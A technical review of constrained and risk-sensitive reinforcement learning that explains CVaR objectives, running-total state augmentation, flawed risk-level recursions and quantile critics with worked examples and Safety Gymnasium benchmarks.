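# Scaling constrained and risk-sensitive reinforcement learning to large and continuous problems

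## Risk, constraints and the problem of size

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Standard methods maximise the average total reward. A high average can hide bad outcomes, so two lines of research change the goal. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second signal, called a cost, and keeps its total under a limit. Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning optimises the bad end of the range of outcomes instead of the average. Both have exact solutions when the problem is small enough to write out as a table. Controlling a robot with dozens of continuous sensor readings is too large a problem for a table, so these exact solutions no longer apply.

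### Returns and costs

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule P(s′|s,a) giving the probability of landing in state s′ after action a in state s, a reward for each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy π gives the probability of each action. A Markov policy looks only at the current state, while a history-dependent policy may use everything that has happened so far. One run from start to finish is an episode, and its return is

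R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Chance enters through the environment and often through the policy too, so R is a random variable. The standard objective is its expectation, E[R].

*Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) introduces a small test problem, the Guarded Maze, in which the policy with the highest average return risks large losses. The state is the agent's position, and the agent can move left, right, up or down, with some noise in the movement. It earns 16 points for reaching the target and loses one point per step, up to a total of 32. The short route to the target crosses a zone where, in 20% of episodes, a guard deducts a random number of points, drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 32. A longer route avoids the zone. The agent does not know in advance whether the guard is there.

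In the maze the danger and the task share one currency, points. Often they do not, and then it makes sense to keep them apart. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) has a cost for each step alongside the reward, and the problem becomes

maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d,

where C is the total cost of an episode and d is the cost limit. There can be several costs, each with its own limit.

Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give two reasons not to handle safety by subtracting a weighted cost from the reward. First, nobody can tell before training which weight corresponds to which level of safety. Too small a penalty yields unsafe behaviour, and too large a one may leave the agent unable to learn anything. Second, a fixed penalty does nothing to keep costs down while the agent is still learning. They also address the objection that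 somebody still has to write the cost function and may write it badly. They reply that people can learn cost functions from human data, just as they learn reward functions, and conjecture that a rule such as "do not strike a human" should carry over between tasks more easily than a reward does.

The CMDP's weakness is that it constrains only expected cost. Suppose a policy has a cost of 0 in 90% of episodes and 250 in the other 10%. Its average cost is 25, so it satisfies a limit of 25, even though one episode in ten reaches ten times that limit. The CMDP treats this policy as just as safe as one with a cost of 25 in every episode. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) criticizes the standard formulation for treating infrequent severe events and frequent mild ones as equivalent.

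Trained agents do behave this way, if less dramatically. In *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026) trained an agent on a simulated driving task with an average-cost limit of 25. Its mean cost was 24.4, within the limit, but 36% of its episodes went over 25, and those episodes cost 46 on average. Limiting the average is right for a cost that adds up across episodes, like fuel or wear, but hard to defend for collisions.

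### The bad tail

Value at risk (VaR) and conditional value at risk (CVaR) measure bad outcomes directly, at a chosen risk level α, say 5%. VaR is the α-quantile of the return, which is the boundary of the worst 5% of outcomes. CVaR is the average outcome within that worst 5%. A smaller α means more caution, and at α = 100% CVaR equals the ordinary mean.

VaR is the simpler number and the worse objective. If everything beyond the boundary becomes ten times as bad, VaR does not move. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, list further defects from their own field, finance: the VaR of two portfolios together can exceed the sum of their separate VaRs, and VaR computed from scenarios can have many local optima, which makes it awkward to optimise. CVaR has neither problem, but its definition looks circular for an optimiser, since one needs the quantile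 before one can average what lies beyond it, and the quantile changes whenever the policy does. Their paper gets rid of the circularity. They wrote the result as a minimum over losses; for returns it reads

CVaR_α(R) = max over y of { y − E[(y − R)₊] / α },

where (x)₊ means x if x is positive and 0 otherwise.

The formula holds because raising y slightly adds that amount to the expression through the first term and subtracts that amount times P(R < y)/α through the second. The expression therefore increases as long as less than a fraction α of outcomes lies below y, and stops increasing once y reaches VaR. At that point E[(y − R)₊]/α is the average shortfall below VaR within the worst α, and subtracting it from VaR gives CVaR. Maximising over y therefore also finds VaR. The expression has a single peak in y and can be estimated from N sampled returns by replacing the expectation with the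 mean of (y − Rᵢ)₊. For any fixed y, what remains is an ordinary expectation, which existing reinforcement learning methods can maximise. Many CVaR methods start from this fact.

The 1999 derivation assumes a distribution without jumps, but in practice episodes often have identical returns, which produce jumps. The follow-up, *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (2002), extends CVaR to such cases. Because high costs are bad, the formula for costs becomes a minimum over y of y + E[(C − y)₊]/α. For the policy that costs 0 or 250, with α = 20%, the minimum is at y = 0 and equals 25/0.2 = 125. This is correct because half of the worst fifth of episodes cost 250 and the other half cost nothing. Averaging all episodes at or above the quantile would wrongly give 25, because the quantile is 0 and the average would include every episode.

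In the maze, the mean toll on the short route is 0.2 × 32 = 6.4 points. The chance of a toll above t is 0.2·e^(−t/32), and setting this equal to 0.05 gives t = 32 ln 4 = 44.4, where the worst 5% begins. Because the exponential distribution is memoryless, a toll that exceeds 44.4 exceeds it by 32 on average, so the average toll within the worst 5% is 76.4. The formula gives the same average. Here E[(C − y)₊]/α equals 128·e^(−y/32), and y + 128·e^(−y/32) has its minimum, 76.4, at y = 44.4.

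| Risk level α | Toll at the boundary (VaR) | Average toll in the worst α (CVaR) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 6.4 |
| 50% | 0 | 12.8 |
| 20% | 0 | 32.0 |
| 5% | 44.4 | 76.4 |
| 1% | 95.9 | 127.9 |

Suppose the short route takes 8 steps and the long one 20, ignoring the noise. The short route returns 16 − 8 − 6.4 = 1.6 on average and the long one 16 − 20 = −4, so an agent that maximises the mean takes the short route past the guard. At α = 5% the short route scores 16 − 8 − 76.4 = −68.4 and the long route still −4. With these step counts, the long route scores better once α falls below about 53%, so an agent need not be extremely cautious to prefer it. An agent that never reaches the goal and meets no guard scores −32, which also beats the short route at α = 5%.

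CVaR does not replace constraints. Ray and colleagues reject safety methods based on a risk measure of a single fixed reward because they conflate doing the task well with doing it safely. This objection is strong when nobody can say how much progress a collision is worth, but it has little force in the maze, where the toll and the steps are counted in the same points. One can also combine the two ideas by limiting the CVaR of the cost.

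### Static and nested risk

So far the risk measure has applied once, to the return of a whole episode. That is static risk. Nested risk, which many papers call iterated or dynamic risk, applies the measure again at every step to whatever is still to come. With ρ for the risk measure, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *A Reductions Approach to Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, write them as

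static: ρ(r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …)

nested: ρ(r₁ + ρ(r₂ + ρ(r₃ + …)))

Static and nested CVaR are different objectives, and their values can differ greatly. In an episode of two independent steps, each costing 100 with probability 10% and otherwise nothing, the total cost is 200 with probability 1% and 100 with probability 18%. At α = 10%, the static CVaR is the mean cost over the worst 10% of outcomes, which is (0.01 × 200 + 0.09 × 100)/0.10 = 110. The nested CVaR first replaces the second step's cost with the mean of its own worst 10%, which is 100, then does the same at the first step. The result is 200, a total that has only a 1% chance of occurring. With three steps the result is 300, which has a 0.1% chance, so the effective risk level shrinks with each added step even though the nominal level stays at 10%.

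Nested risk is still attractive because it has an optimal Markov policy and Bellman equations, the step-by-step recursions on which most of reinforcement learning rests. Static risk has neither on the original states, because the best action can depend on how much reward the agent has already collected. Wang and colleagues note that nested risk can be too cautious in some cases and too risky in others, and that its value is harder to interpret; they leave the choice to the user. Most people who say they care about the worst 5% of episodes mean static risk, which is not what an algorithm for nested risk optimises.

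### Exact methods and where they stop

For a finite problem with known transition probabilities, value iteration finds the best policy for the mean. It keeps a table V with one number per state and sweeps through it again and again, applying

V(s) ← max over a of { r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) }.

Each sweep shrinks the largest error by at least the factor γ, and the table converges to the optimal values.

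A cost limit does not fit into this recursion directly. It does fit into a linear program, a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints, and the lecture notes *Linear Programming Methods* (2009) set out how. The unknowns are state-action frequencies x(s,a), the discounted share of time that the agent spends in state s taking action a. They must be non-negative and must balance at every state s′:

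Σ x(s′,a) = (1 − γ) μ(s′) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) x(s,a),

where the left-hand sum runs over actions, the right-hand one over all states and actions, and μ(s′) is the probability of starting in s′. Any x that satisfies these equations belongs to some policy, which takes action a in state s with probability x(s,a) divided by the total for s. The expected reward is the linear sum Σ x(s,a) r(s,a), and the cost limit is one more linear row, Σ x(s,a) c(s,a) ≤ (1 − γ)d. A standard solver does the rest.

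Some deterministic policy is always optimal in an unconstrained MDP, but once a constraint adds its extra row, the optimal policy generally needs randomness, and more of it as the constraints multiply. Suppose an agent can follow a slow policy with return 10 and cost 0 or a fast one with return 20 and cost 50, under a cost limit of 25. Using each half the time gives an average return of 15 at an average cost of 25, which meets the limit and is better than the slow policy alone. However, if the agent chooses between them at random once, at the start of each episode, half of all episodes cost twice the limit. An exact solution to the CMDP can therefore be too cautious in some episodes and far exceed the limit in others, and better optimisation will not remove this behaviour.

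Both methods need an entry for every state, so the obvious way to apply them to continuous states is to divide the state space into a grid. Saldi (2018) proved in *Finite-State Approximations to Discounted and Average Cost Constrained Markov Decision Processes* that the optimal value of the finite-state model converges to that of the original constrained problem as the grid is refined. But the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A coarse grid with ten cells per dimension has 10¹⁰ cells in ten dimensions, and storing one four-byte number for each takes 40 gigabytes. A full transition table for a single action would have 10²⁰ entries, mostly zeros. Halving the width of the cells multiplies their number by 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

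Even ten dimensions is modest. A common benchmark robot, described below, receives 60 numbers at each step. Dividing each reading into ten intervals gives 10⁶⁰ cells, and dividing each into just high and low still gives about 10¹⁸. Some of these readings are redundant because they follow from the positions of the objects around the robot, but there are ten such objects, and their positions on a flat floor alone make 20 coordinates. The number of actions also grows quickly. A four-legged robot with eight motors and ten torque levels per motor has 10⁸ possible actions in every cell. All this also assumes that the transition probabilities are known, but in most applications one can only run the system and observe what happens.

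### Networks in place of the table

Function approximation replaces the table by a model with adjustable parameters, today nearly always a neural network, that takes the state as input and returns a value or a distribution over actions. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used networks with two hidden layers of 64 units for its simpler robots. With 60 inputs and two outputs, such a network has about 8,200 parameters, compared with 10⁶⁰ table entries. It needs far fewer because it generalises, giving similar outputs for similar states, including states the agent has never visited. But changing a parameter to fix the output in one state changes it in many others, and the convergence proofs for tables no longer apply as they stand. Rare states, which are often the ones that matter for safety, are affected most because they contribute little to the training data.

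Most methods for continuous actions use two kinds of network, an actor and a critic. The actor is the policy. Given a state, it typically outputs the mean and spread of a bell curve from which the agent draws its action. The critic estimates the expected return from taking action a in state s. Training moves the critic's estimate towards the observed reward plus its discounted estimate for the next state, and shifts the actor towards actions with higher estimates. A constrained method usually adds a second critic for the cost. A distributional critic estimates the whole distribution of returns instead of the mean alone, which helps when the objective depends on the tail of that distribution.

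Methods also differ in which experience they learn from. An on-policy method updates the policy using only episodes that the current policy has just generated, then discards them. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm that limits how far each update moves the policy, is on-policy. An off-policy method such as soft actor-critic stores experience and reuses it many times, which reduces the data needed but means learning from episodes generated by earlier policies. This choice also affects how well a method can estimate constraints and risk. Fresh episodes give a direct estimate of the current policy's cost, but there are never many of them. Ji and colleagues collected 20,000 steps per update for their single-agent methods. With episodes of 1,000 steps, that is 20 episodes, so an estimate of the worst 5% would rest on a single episode.

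### The standard test tasks

Much of the evidence on these methods comes from one family of simulated robots. OpenAI released the original suite, *Safety Gym* (2019), alongside the paper by Ray and colleagues. Ji and colleagues rebuilt it as Safety Gymnasium, adding robots, tasks and a library of 16 algorithms. Task names combine robot, task and difficulty, so CarGoal1, the driving task on which Moghimi and Ávila Pires measured those overshoots, is the Car robot on the Goal task at level 1.

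The simplest robot, Point, moves on a plane with one control for driving and one for turning. Car has two independently driven wheels, Racecar steers like a real car, and Doggo and Ant walk on four legs. In the navigation tasks, a robot must reach a series of goals (Goal), press the right buttons (Button), push a box to a target (Push) or circle inside a bounded area (Circle). The obstacles include fragile vases, moving objects called gremlins, and hazards, which are areas of the floor that incur a cost when the robot enters them. According to Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* page, level 1 of that task has eight hazards and one vase, which incurs no cost when hit, while level 2 has ten hazards and ten vases that do incur a cost. An episode lasts 1,000 steps. The robot earns reward for progress towards the goal and a bonus for reaching it. It perceives its surroundings through 48 simulated lidar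 readings. Point's 12 body sensors bring the total to the 60 numbers above, and Car's 24 bring it to 72. The layout changes at random with each episode, so memorising a path does not help.

The Velocity tasks are simpler. A walking, hopping or swimming robot earns reward for moving fast and incurs a cost of 1 for each time step above a speed limit.

At every step the simulator returns reward and cost as separate numbers, as the example code in Safety-Gymnasium's *Basic Usage* shows, and the costs add up over the episode without discounting. The usual limit is 25 per episode, which permits speeding for 2.5% of the time in a Velocity task of 1,000 steps. Plain PPO ignores the cost and exceeds this limit. Ji and colleagues measured average costs of 48 on PointGoal1, 399 on CarButton1 and 944 on the Ant velocity task, where the robot was speeding nearly all the time.

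The usual comparison checks whether each method's average cost is below 25, then ranks the methods that pass by their return. Because the check uses an average, a policy that costs 0 in most episodes and 250 in a few can pass. Ray and colleagues also recommended reporting the average cost over all of training, which final scores leave out, because a robot that learns in the real world can do damage while it is learning.

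## Adding the running total to the state

Value iteration needs only one number per state because the expected total is the sum of the expected rewards, so rewards already collected don't affect the mean of those still to come. Earlier rewards matter for static CVaR because an episode's total determines whether it is among the worst 5%. *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026), which derives sample bounds for static risk measures, attributes the difficulty to nonlinearity. The objective applies a nonlinear function to the total, which cannot be split into one term for the present and one for the future.

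### Why the best action depends on the past

In an example episode with two steps, the first step gives 0 or 10 points with equal probability, regardless of what the agent does. Either way, the agent reaches the same state, where it can choose a safe action that adds nothing or a gamble that adds 12 points or subtracts 8 with equal probability. At α = 50%, the four deterministic policies compare as follows.

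| Policy | Possible returns | Mean of the worst half |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 0 (50%), 10 (50%) | 0 |
| Always gamble | −8, 2, 12, 22 (25% each) | −3 |
| Gamble only after the 10 | 0 (50%), 2 (25%), 22 (25%) | 0 |
| Gamble only after the 0 | −8 (25%), 10 (50%), 12 (25%) | 1 |

The best policy gambles only after a bad start. Such an episode will probably fall in the bad half anyway, so the agent should take the option with the higher mean. After a good start, a loss would put an otherwise decent episode in the tail. A Markov policy cannot depend on how the episode started, because both starts lead to the same state. Randomising does not help, because gambling with probability p gives a CVaR of −3p. The best Markov policy therefore never gambles and scores 0. Wang and colleagues built a small problem of this kind in which every Markov policy is provably suboptimal, and their algorithms,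 which use the construction below, found the optimal policy.

### One number in place of the history

A policy that may consult the entire history is hopeless to tabulate, since the number of possible histories explodes with the length of the episode. Bäuerle and Ott (2011), in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria*, showed that a single extra number can replace it. ("Average value at risk" is another name for CVaR.) Their starting point is the formula of Rockafellar and Uryasev, now with a maximisation over policies in front:

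max over π of max over y of { y − E[(y − R)₊] / α }.

Two maximisations can trade places freely, because the best pair of π and y is the same whichever one looks for first. The problem becomes

max over y of { y − (1/α) · min over π of E[(y − R)₊] }.

For a fixed threshold y, the inner problem asks for the policy with the smallest expected shortfall below y. This is an ordinary expectation, and past rewards affect it only through their sum. Let z be the total reward so far minus y. It starts at −y, and each reward r changes it to z + r. In the new problem, the agent's only reward is min(0, z), the negative of the shortfall, which it receives at the end of the episode. On the augmented states (s, z), this is an ordinary decision problem with a Bellman equation and an optimal Markov policy. Solving it for each y and then choosing the best y solves the original problem.

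With discounting, the update is z ← (z + r)/γ. Later rewards count for less in the total, so dividing by γ puts the margin on the same scale as the rewards still to come. Wang and colleagues track the same quantity with the opposite sign and call it a budget.

In the two-step example, the best threshold is y = 10, so z starts at −10. If the first reward is 0, z stays at −10. The safe action would end 10 points short, while the gamble would end 18 points short half the time and otherwise not at all, an average of 9, so the agent gambles. If the first reward is 10, z rises to 0. The safe action would have no shortfall and the gamble would have an average shortfall of 4, so the agent plays safe. The average shortfall over both cases is 4.5, which gives 10 − 4.5/0.5 = 1, the value in the table.

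A local search over y can miss the best value. For any one policy, the expression has a single peak in y, but when the policy is optimized for each y, the curve is the maximum of many such curves. Here it equals 0 for every y from 0 to 8, rises to 1 at y = 10 and returns to 0 by y = 12. A search that starts at y = 4 and only moves uphill never leaves the plateau. Since y is a single number, a global search is usually feasible.

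This problem never requires a randomised policy, though a problem with a limit on average cost can. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026), which applies the construction to rewards learned from people's judgements, notes that randomising cannot reduce the expected shortfall and that working backwards from the last step gives a deterministic optimal policy on the augmented states.

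### Rewards along the way

*Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) identifies two defects in the 2011 formulation. The first is that reward arrives only at the end. On a 1,000-step task, the agent would receive 999 zeros and then one number, with no indication of which actions were responsible. If the problem has no last step, the reward never arrives.

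The other defect is in the Bellman equation for discounted problems without a last step. Its operator, the rule that each sweep of value iteration applies, is

(TV)(s,z) = max over a of γ E[ V(s′, (z + r)/γ) ].

There is no reward term, so the function that is zero everywhere satisfies V = TV. Because T shrinks differences by the factor γ, it is the only bounded function that does. The true value function is unbounded, because the shortfall grows without limit as z falls. Bäuerle and Ott's convergence result holds within a special class of unbounded functions, which must, among other things, never decrease as z rises and never change faster than z does. It is unclear how to make a neural network meet these conditions. Even a table has a problem, because it covers a finite range of z and its values are therefore always bounded. Repeated updates shrink those values towards zero, or leave them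 there if they start at zero. Episodes of fixed length avoid this second problem, because the payment at the last step gives the recursion a fixed starting point.

Muni and colleagues keep the augmented state and change the reward. At each step the agent receives

r̃ = min(0, z + r) − min(0, z),

which is the change in the shortfall at that step. Suppose z starts at 10, meaning a threshold of −10, and the rewards are −4, −8 and −6 without discounting.

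| Step | Reward | z before | z after | Original payment | Per-step payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | 10 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −8 | 6 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| 3 | −6 | −2 | −8 | −8 | −6 |

The return is −18, which falls 8 short of the threshold, and both schemes give a total reward of −8. In general, the per-step rewards add up to the end-of-episode reward minus the starting value of min(0, z). The agent cannot influence that starting value, so the ranking of policies does not change. This technique is called potential-based shaping in ordinary reinforcement learning.

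The new reward can also be positive. In an example from the paper with γ = 0.5, z starts at 0 and the original rewards are 1, −3 and 1, followed by zeros forever. The margin z goes to 2, then −2, then −2 again, and the new rewards are 0, −1 and 1. Their discounted sum is −0.25, which equals the original return, 1 − 1.5 + 0.25. In the same example, the 2011 scheme gives a reward of zero at every step.

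Adding r̃ to the Bellman operator repairs the convergence problem as well. If no reward exceeds r_max in size, the new value function stays between −r_max/(1 − γ) and r_max/(1 − γ). The operator is a contraction with factor γ on all bounded functions, and its only fixed point is the correct value function, which we can call V̄. Value iteration can therefore start from a table of zeros. Outside the same interval, V̄ no longer changes with z, so one can clip z there without losing anything. Far above the threshold, no run of bad luck can produce a shortfall and V̄ is zero. Far below it, every point counts in full and V̄ equals the best ordinary mean return. The optimal CVaR is then

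max over z of { [V̄(s₀,z) + min(0,z)] / α − z }.

The risk level α appears only in this last search, so one solution for all z gives the optimal policy for every risk level. Each risk level has its own starting value of z.

The repair changes when the signal arrives, but the signal is still rare when α is small. If all the environment's rewards are zero or negative and the threshold sits at the 5% quantile, about 95% of episodes never fall below it, so their training rewards are zero at every step. Muni and colleagues link the older scheme's sparse reward to the workarounds others have needed in CVaR training, such as capping returns or introducing caution gradually. Dense training rewards may reduce the need for these workarounds, but probably won't eliminate it.

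### The price of a grid

Even with a finite set of ordinary states, z is continuous. Muni and colleagues put it on a grid with spacing Δ and round after every step. With rewards that are never positive, always rounding down gives a value below the true optimum and always rounding up gives one above it, so two runs bracket the answer. (Subtracting a constant from every reward makes them all non-positive without changing which policy is best.) The error in the optimal CVaR is at most

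γΔ / ((1 − γ)α).

The policy from the lower run also comes with a guarantee: its actual CVaR is at least the value computed for it.

Satisfying the bound requires many grid points. Suppose that rewards lie between −1 and 0, so that returns lie between −100 and 0 at γ = 0.99. An error of at most 1 at α = 5% requires a spacing of about 0.0005, or roughly 396,000 grid points for every ordinary state. At α = 100%, the same accuracy requires 19,800 points. The number of points scales with 1/α because the CVaR formula divides by α, which magnifies any error in the expected shortfall.

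Learning from experience does not require 396,000 times as much data, though, because once the agent has seen a reward and a next state, it can calculate what z would have become from any starting value. The paper's Q-learning algorithm, which learns a value for each action by trial and error, therefore uses each observed transition to update every grid point at once. Under the usual conditions on step sizes and exploration, it converges to the solution of the gridded problem. The extra coordinate requires more computation and memory but no additional interaction with the environment.

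The experiments use a small map that a robot must cross, with some noise in its movement. The robot loses 1 point for each step and 10 for each crater. The team used 5,000 values of z and 10 random seeds to compute policies for risk levels (α) from 1% to 100%, then ran each policy for 10,000 episodes. As α fell, the bad tail of the returns shrank and the robot entered fewer craters. At small α, the policies from both value iteration and Q-learning had a better CVaR than the policy that maximises the mean. The two methods agreed closely except for α between 50% and 60%, where the robot switches from a corridor along the bottom of the map to a longer, safer route and the results of Q-learning varied more. Upper and lower bounds converged as the grid became finer, although the true optimum was approximated by a run with 10,000 grid points. These results confirm the theory on a problem small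 enough to fit in a table. The team suggests neural networks as the next step but did not test them.

### Tracking the remaining risk level instead

For years many researchers considered the running total impractical because it is continuous and has no natural bounds. In 2015 Chow and colleagues proposed tracking the remaining risk level instead, which always lies between 0 and 1. Their idea starts from an equivalent definition of CVaR, in which an opponent may multiply the probability of any outcome by up to 1/α, provided that the probabilities still sum to one. The opponent lowers the mean as far as possible by putting all the weight on the worst fraction α of outcomes, and the resulting mean is the CVaR.

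The opponent can also spread this distortion over the steps of an episode. If it multiplies the probability of the next state s′ by ξ(s′), then the risk level left in that state is α·ξ(s′), and

CVaR_α(R) = min over ξ of Σ P(s′) ξ(s′) CVaR_{αξ(s′)}(R | s′).

This is correct for a fixed Markov policy. Chow and colleagues turned it into a method for finding policies by maximising over actions at each step, with the remaining risk level as the extra state coordinate. Because the risk level always lies between 0 and 1, the same grid works for every problem. Several later algorithms use the recursion.

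Hau, Delage and colleagues proved in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) that the recursion can give the wrong answer no matter how fine the grid is. In one of their examples, at α = 50%, the recursion predicts a CVaR of 100, but the policy it selects has a CVaR of 0 and another policy achieves 50. The following rewards reproduce these figures. An episode starts with equal probability in a lucky state, which gives a reward of 200, or in a decision state with three actions. Passing gives 0. A small bet loses 100 or wins 200 with equal probability. A big bet loses 600 with probability 1/4 and otherwise wins 600.

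The true value of each choice is its average payoff over the worst half of episodes. If the agent passes, those episodes all pay 0, so the average is 0. With the big bet, an eighth of all episodes lose 600 and the other three eighths in the worst half pay 200, so the average is again 0. With the small bet, a quarter of all episodes lose 100 and another quarter pay 200, so the average is 50.

Now let w be the weight that the opponent puts on the decision state. With these starting probabilities w can be anything from 0 to 1, and the remaining risk level in the decision state also equals w. For each w, the recursion uses the action that is best at that level:

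- Up to w = 0.5, passing is best, and the total is 200(1 − w).
- Above w = 0.5, the big bet is best, and the total is 400w − 100.

The lowest point is 100, at w = 0.5, and this is the value the recursion returns. But a real agent has to commit to an action, and the opponent can then reduce the total to 0 by moving w to 1 if the agent passed, or to 0.25 if it took the big bet. The small bet is the best commitment, but the recursion never selects it because, for each w, one of the other two actions is better.

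The recursion is wrong because it reverses the order of two operations. The problem requires the maximum over policies of the minimum over distortions, but the recursion computes the minimum over distortions of the maximum over policies, which is never smaller and can be larger. Bäuerle and Ott swap two maximisations, which cannot create such a gap. Hau and colleagues confirm that their result does not affect the running-total method. They also show that a recursion on risk levels works for VaR, because there too both operations are maximisations.

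The overestimate can be arbitrarily large. The recursion rates the big bet as highly as passing, and raising the stakes leaves the prediction at 100 while the bet's true CVaR keeps falling. Similar failures can occur at any α strictly between 0 and 1. Hau and colleagues suspect that the error went unnoticed because the formula is right for evaluating a policy and fails only when used to choose one. The error had already reached applications, including motion planning for automated vehicles.

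Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, explain why the recursion fails. In the example, the selected policy passes when the remaining risk level is at most 50% and bets big when it is higher. At w = 0.5 it passes, and the worst half of its episodes is then all the episodes that reach the decision state. This corresponds to a remaining risk level of 100% in that state, where the same policy would have bet big. No assignment of risk levels matches both the policy's actions and its actual worst episodes. Godbout and Durand prove that the recursion overestimates the CVaR whenever this happens, and that it never underestimates it.

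They also use the same example to show that no single policy of this kind is optimal for all starting risk levels. The prospect of such a policy had been one of the method's main attractions.

| Starting α | Best action | CVaR | Remaining risk level in the decision state | Best threshold y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Pass | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 50% | Small bet | 50 | 50% | 200 |
| 75% | Big bet | 133 | 50% | 600 |

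At all three starting levels, the agent reaches the decision state with a remaining risk level of 50%, but each starting level requires a different action. A policy that depends only on the state and the remaining risk level therefore cannot choose the right action in all three cases. Adding the running total z solves this because z is 0, −200 or −600 on arrival (last column), so the three cases are different augmented states.

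Godbout and Durand recommend training a separate policy for each risk level of interest, and say the Bäuerle–Ott approach handles only one starting level at a time. Muni and colleagues' results contradict the second claim, since their value function covers all starting levels in one run. The risk-level coordinate's remaining advantage is that it needs no knowledge of the scale of rewards. The clipping result weakens this advantage because it confines z to a known interval, although the interval widens with the horizon. Until someone finds a corrected recursion, the running total is the safer choice for static CVaR.

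### Other objectives, and the step to neural networks

Little in the construction is specific to CVaR. For a fixed y the agent maximises the expectation of a function of its total, and the running total is enough for any such function u. Wang and colleagues use this for the whole family of objectives of the form

max over b of { b + E[u(R − b)] },

known as optimized certainty equivalents. Depending on u, this gives CVaR, a trade-off between mean and variance, or entropic risk, which weights losses exponentially. According to *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026), Bäuerle and co-authors had extended the approach to expected utilities in 2014 and to spectral risk measures, which blend CVaRs at several levels, in 2021. The same paper describes a further role for the running total. The objective concerns the distribution of returns as seen from the start, and the running total keeps later decisions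 consistent with it.

*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) treats these problems together under the name stock augmentation, where the stock is the running total. Its recursion stores a distribution of returns for each augmented state instead of a mean. The paper identifies conditions on the objective under which this recursion finds the best policy. The method covers expected utilities and constraints, including a trade-off between minimizing constraint violations and earning a high mean return. It can handle some objectives that classic dynamic programming cannot, even with the stock in the state. If the running total counts cost instead of reward, the number added to the state is the remaining cost budget.

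Some risk-sensitive problems do not need the running total in the state. With exponential utility and no discounting, the reward collected so far only multiplies the objective by a constant, so it cannot change the best action. In optimal stopping, the only decision is when to stop and collect a single payment, so nothing accumulates. *CVaR Deep Optimal Stopping* (2026) proves that the current state and the time are sufficient for this problem once the threshold is fixed. *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses a different objective, minimising the CVaR of the cost in a single period of a system that has settled into a steady state. This objective requires no running total, but it cannot distinguish isolated bad periods from a long streak of them, and that difference matters a great deal for the total over an episode.

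The running total is attractive for large problems because a neural network can take it as one more input. A table would need 5,000 times as many entries to cover 5,000 values of z, while the small network that Ji and colleagues used for their simpler robots would gain 64 weights, an increase of less than 1%. Ávila Pires and colleagues built such an agent, DηN (pronounced "din"), to optimise expected utilities. It adds the stock to QR-DQN, a deep Q-learning method that estimates quantiles of the return.

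The larger difficulty is in training. The network now has to choose well for combinations of state and margin, including many that rarely occur together. The best action can change abruptly at a particular z, as in the two-step example, but networks tend to give similar outputs for similar inputs. With discounting, z also needs clipping or rescaling before it enters the network, because at γ = 0.99, repeated division by γ multiplies the starting margin by about 23,000 over 1,000 steps.

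Off-policy methods can make up for some of this by replaying stored transitions with other values of z, as in the tabular Q-learning algorithm. An on-policy method such as PPO cannot do this directly, because its policy might have chosen different actions with a different z.

When a network estimates the values, the search over y favours thresholds whose CVaR the network overestimates, because it selects the threshold with the highest estimate. The tabular error bounds do not cover this error. One safeguard is to run fresh episodes from several candidate thresholds and compare the measured CVaRs, but at α = 5%, 1,000 episodes per candidate leave only 50 in the tail from which to estimate CVaR.

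## Learning the whole distribution of returns

A distributional critic learns the distribution of returns for each state and action from every stored transition, so it can estimate CVaR without new episodes for each candidate threshold. One can compute any risk measure from this distribution, but the obvious way of using it to choose actions is wrong.

### How a quantile critic learns

An ordinary critic estimates only the mean return of each action. Dabney, Rowland and colleagues (2017) introduced QR-DQN in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression*. It has N outputs per action, θ₁ to θ_N, and output i estimates the quantile of the return at level τᵢ = (i − 0.5)/N. With 50 outputs, the levels are 1%, 3%, 5%, and so on up to 99%. Together, the outputs describe a distribution with probability 1/N on each value. An earlier method, C51, instead fixed a grid of possible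 returns and learned their probabilities, so the user had to know the range of returns in advance.

The outputs learn by quantile regression. For an estimate θ at level τ and an observed value x, the loss is

τ(x − θ) if x ≥ θ, and (1 − τ)(θ − x) if x < θ.

At τ = 5%, each value above the estimate raises it by 0.05 of a step, and each value below lowers it by 0.95 of a step. These adjustments cancel when 5% of the values lie below the estimate, which makes it the 5% quantile. A common variant uses a squared loss for small errors, so the adjustment shrinks as the estimate approaches the value.

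Like an ordinary critic, a quantile critic builds its targets from its own estimates. After a transition from s to s′ with reward r, it computes N targets r + γθⱼ(s′,a′), where a′ is the next action and θⱼ is the critic's j-th output. If r = 3, γ = 0.9 and the four outputs for (s′,a′) are −10, 0, 10 and 20, the targets are −6, 3, 12 and 21. Every output for (s,a) moves in response to every target, so 50 outputs give 2,500 output-target pairs. Over many transitions, different next states supply different targets, and the learned distribution comes to reflect the randomness of the environment.

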